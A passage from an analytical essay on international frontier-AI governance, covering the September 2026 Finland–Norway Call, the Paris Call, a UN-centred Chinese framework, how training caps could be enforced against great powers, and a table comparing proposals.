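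Scher and colleagues would let development resume once experts broadly agreed that methods for keeping a superintelligent system under control worked. Finke sees difficulties with leaving such a decision to an expert council, because governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts and might refuse to join if experts could decide for them. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising the limit in stages. But developers who expected the period to end without renewal could use it to prepare a burst of training for the day the limits lifted.

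### A call that the leading states did not sign

Governments have so far endorsed much less than any of these designs propose. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) lists 22 leaders at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. That is one country fewer than the count cited earlier. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

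The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted testing. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

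The comparison with the atomic agency overstates what the leaders proposed. The agency has inspectors and can report a violator to the Security Council, whereas the leaders asked UN members only to explore a body that would bring states together to talk. The Call is not binding and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also does not explicitly ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The body would also need to learn that a threshold had been crossed, and a developer and perhaps its government would know first.

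The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, contrasts the wider institution that the signatories want with the private channel between Washington and Beijing, which excludes other countries. The author fears that the two powers could eventually use their dialogue to set rules for everyone else.

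The signatories have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to the chip-machine maker ASML, and Singapore and the Emirates host data centres that foreign companies want to use. The EU can also keep products out of its large market. Its AI Act bars the sale of non-compliant systems, which Scholefield and colleagues compare to Trager and colleagues' trade restrictions. The signatories could therefore limit imports without American or Chinese consent, though the Call does not mention doing so. Such limits would hurt the signatories' own businesses, which use American models.

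Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws on AI and computer intrusion against the companies now, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about the timing, but their enforcement would not reach a Chinese developer that sells nothing in either place.

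France took up the subject in November with the non-binding Paris Call. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September Call among the efforts it builds on. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). The US government did not join, although three of the largest American AI companies did.

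The developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting their models down. Evaluators' non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, which could become a form of listing, though of models rather than states. The French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

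### A framework centred on the United Nations

China is likely to object to the penalties in these designs as much as to the obligations. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which also circulated as a research preprint in November 2026, gives an idea of what these objections might be. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it, and researchers at Chinese institutions and conference staff wrote the text. Contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies, and from universities in several countries.

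They want a system centred on the United Nations, with equal access to AI for developing countries and wide representation. For compliance, they rely mainly on clearer responsibilities for governments, companies and other bodies, and better coordination among them. They also argue that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. The record on chips only partly supports this. Smuggling has been substantial, but Chinese developers still have far less computing power than American ones.

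If Beijing takes a similar view, it would readily accept assistance and might tolerate common standards, but it would resist the export limits that most of the other designs depend on.

### What holds a great power to its promise?

Finke considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap training. Members could enforce it by holding keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt a violator's development by withholding its key. Or they could rely on ordinary measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. Finke hopes for the keys but assumes that they do not exist. Without them, he writes, only minor material factors would bind the great powers, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

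This is a problem for designs that rely on listing. Listing works on small countries by threatening their access to markets, a loss that a leading AI state has little reason to fear. That leaves only R, the reputational loss itself. Under the earlier condition for cheating, with an even chance of detection and no other penalty, R would have to exceed 20 to deter a gain of 10, and 400 to deter a gain of 200, compared with the value of 2 in the invented example.

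Finke adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and he is uncertain whether they will. A government that expected AI to make it less dependent on its partners would care less about their opinion, and it would be most likely to expect this just when it was about to pull ahead.

Listing may also be too slow, since FATF and ICAO have needed six months or more to act publicly against a state. Finke would let a state withdraw lawfully after four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it, so a leading state could give notice and be free of the limit before a listing body had finished its enquiries. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. That notice period is shorter than most,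 at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one survey. A longer one would give a listing body time to act, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join.

Finke's assumption is deliberately pessimistic and may understate the signatories' own reasons to keep the limit. He also supposes that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which would give them reason to comply whatever other countries thought of them. A list could still help by giving every government the same verdict on who had broken the rules, making it harder for a violator to deny the breach or for its allies to ignore it. But the verdict would have to be enforced, and shared keys are a long way off. Ansari finds that enforcement built into chips is among the tools a treaty most needs and among the least developed.

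### Which tools each proposal includes

The table includes jurisdictional certification for comparison.

| Proposal | Assistance | Listing | Import limits | Export limits | Plan for a leading state that defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Shared inspectors and training | Yes, through certificates | Yes | Yes | Members would cut trade, if they were willing to |
| Chips for Peace | Shared benefits of AI | No | No | Yes | None for the United States |
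| Customer checks with a FATF-style body | Not central | Yes | No | Refusal of chips and cloud services | None |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Suggested as an incentive | No | Trade suggested as an incentive | Trade suggested as an incentive | Its own government must pause the model |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Not central | No | Possible as a sanction | Yes | Sanctions, then force as a last resort |
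| Benefit-sharing schemes | Yes | No | No | Loss of shared technology | None |
| September 2026 Call | Expertise and testing for all regions | No | No | No | A meeting of states |

The most common gap is in the last column. Apart from the threat of force, which is hardly usable between nuclear powers, the designs rely on a leading state to restrain itself or on weaker partners to give up that state's chips, models and markets.

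Another recurring gap is in the independent detection of breaches. National regulators would inspect companies under certification, national institutes would do most of the testing under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, and cloud companies would report on their own customers. These arrangements protect secrets, but they let a government that wants to break the rules control much of the evidence. Scher and colleagues' monitored data centres go furthest towards independent checks.

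Import limits are rare in these proposals, although they are the measure that countries without chip industries could apply themselves. Export limits are common, but they would deter China better if it could get the existing ones lifted by complying. FATF's action plans and the American aviation ratings both give a state a way to regain its standing, whereas the AI proposals describe how a state would lose access in much more detail than how it could regain it.
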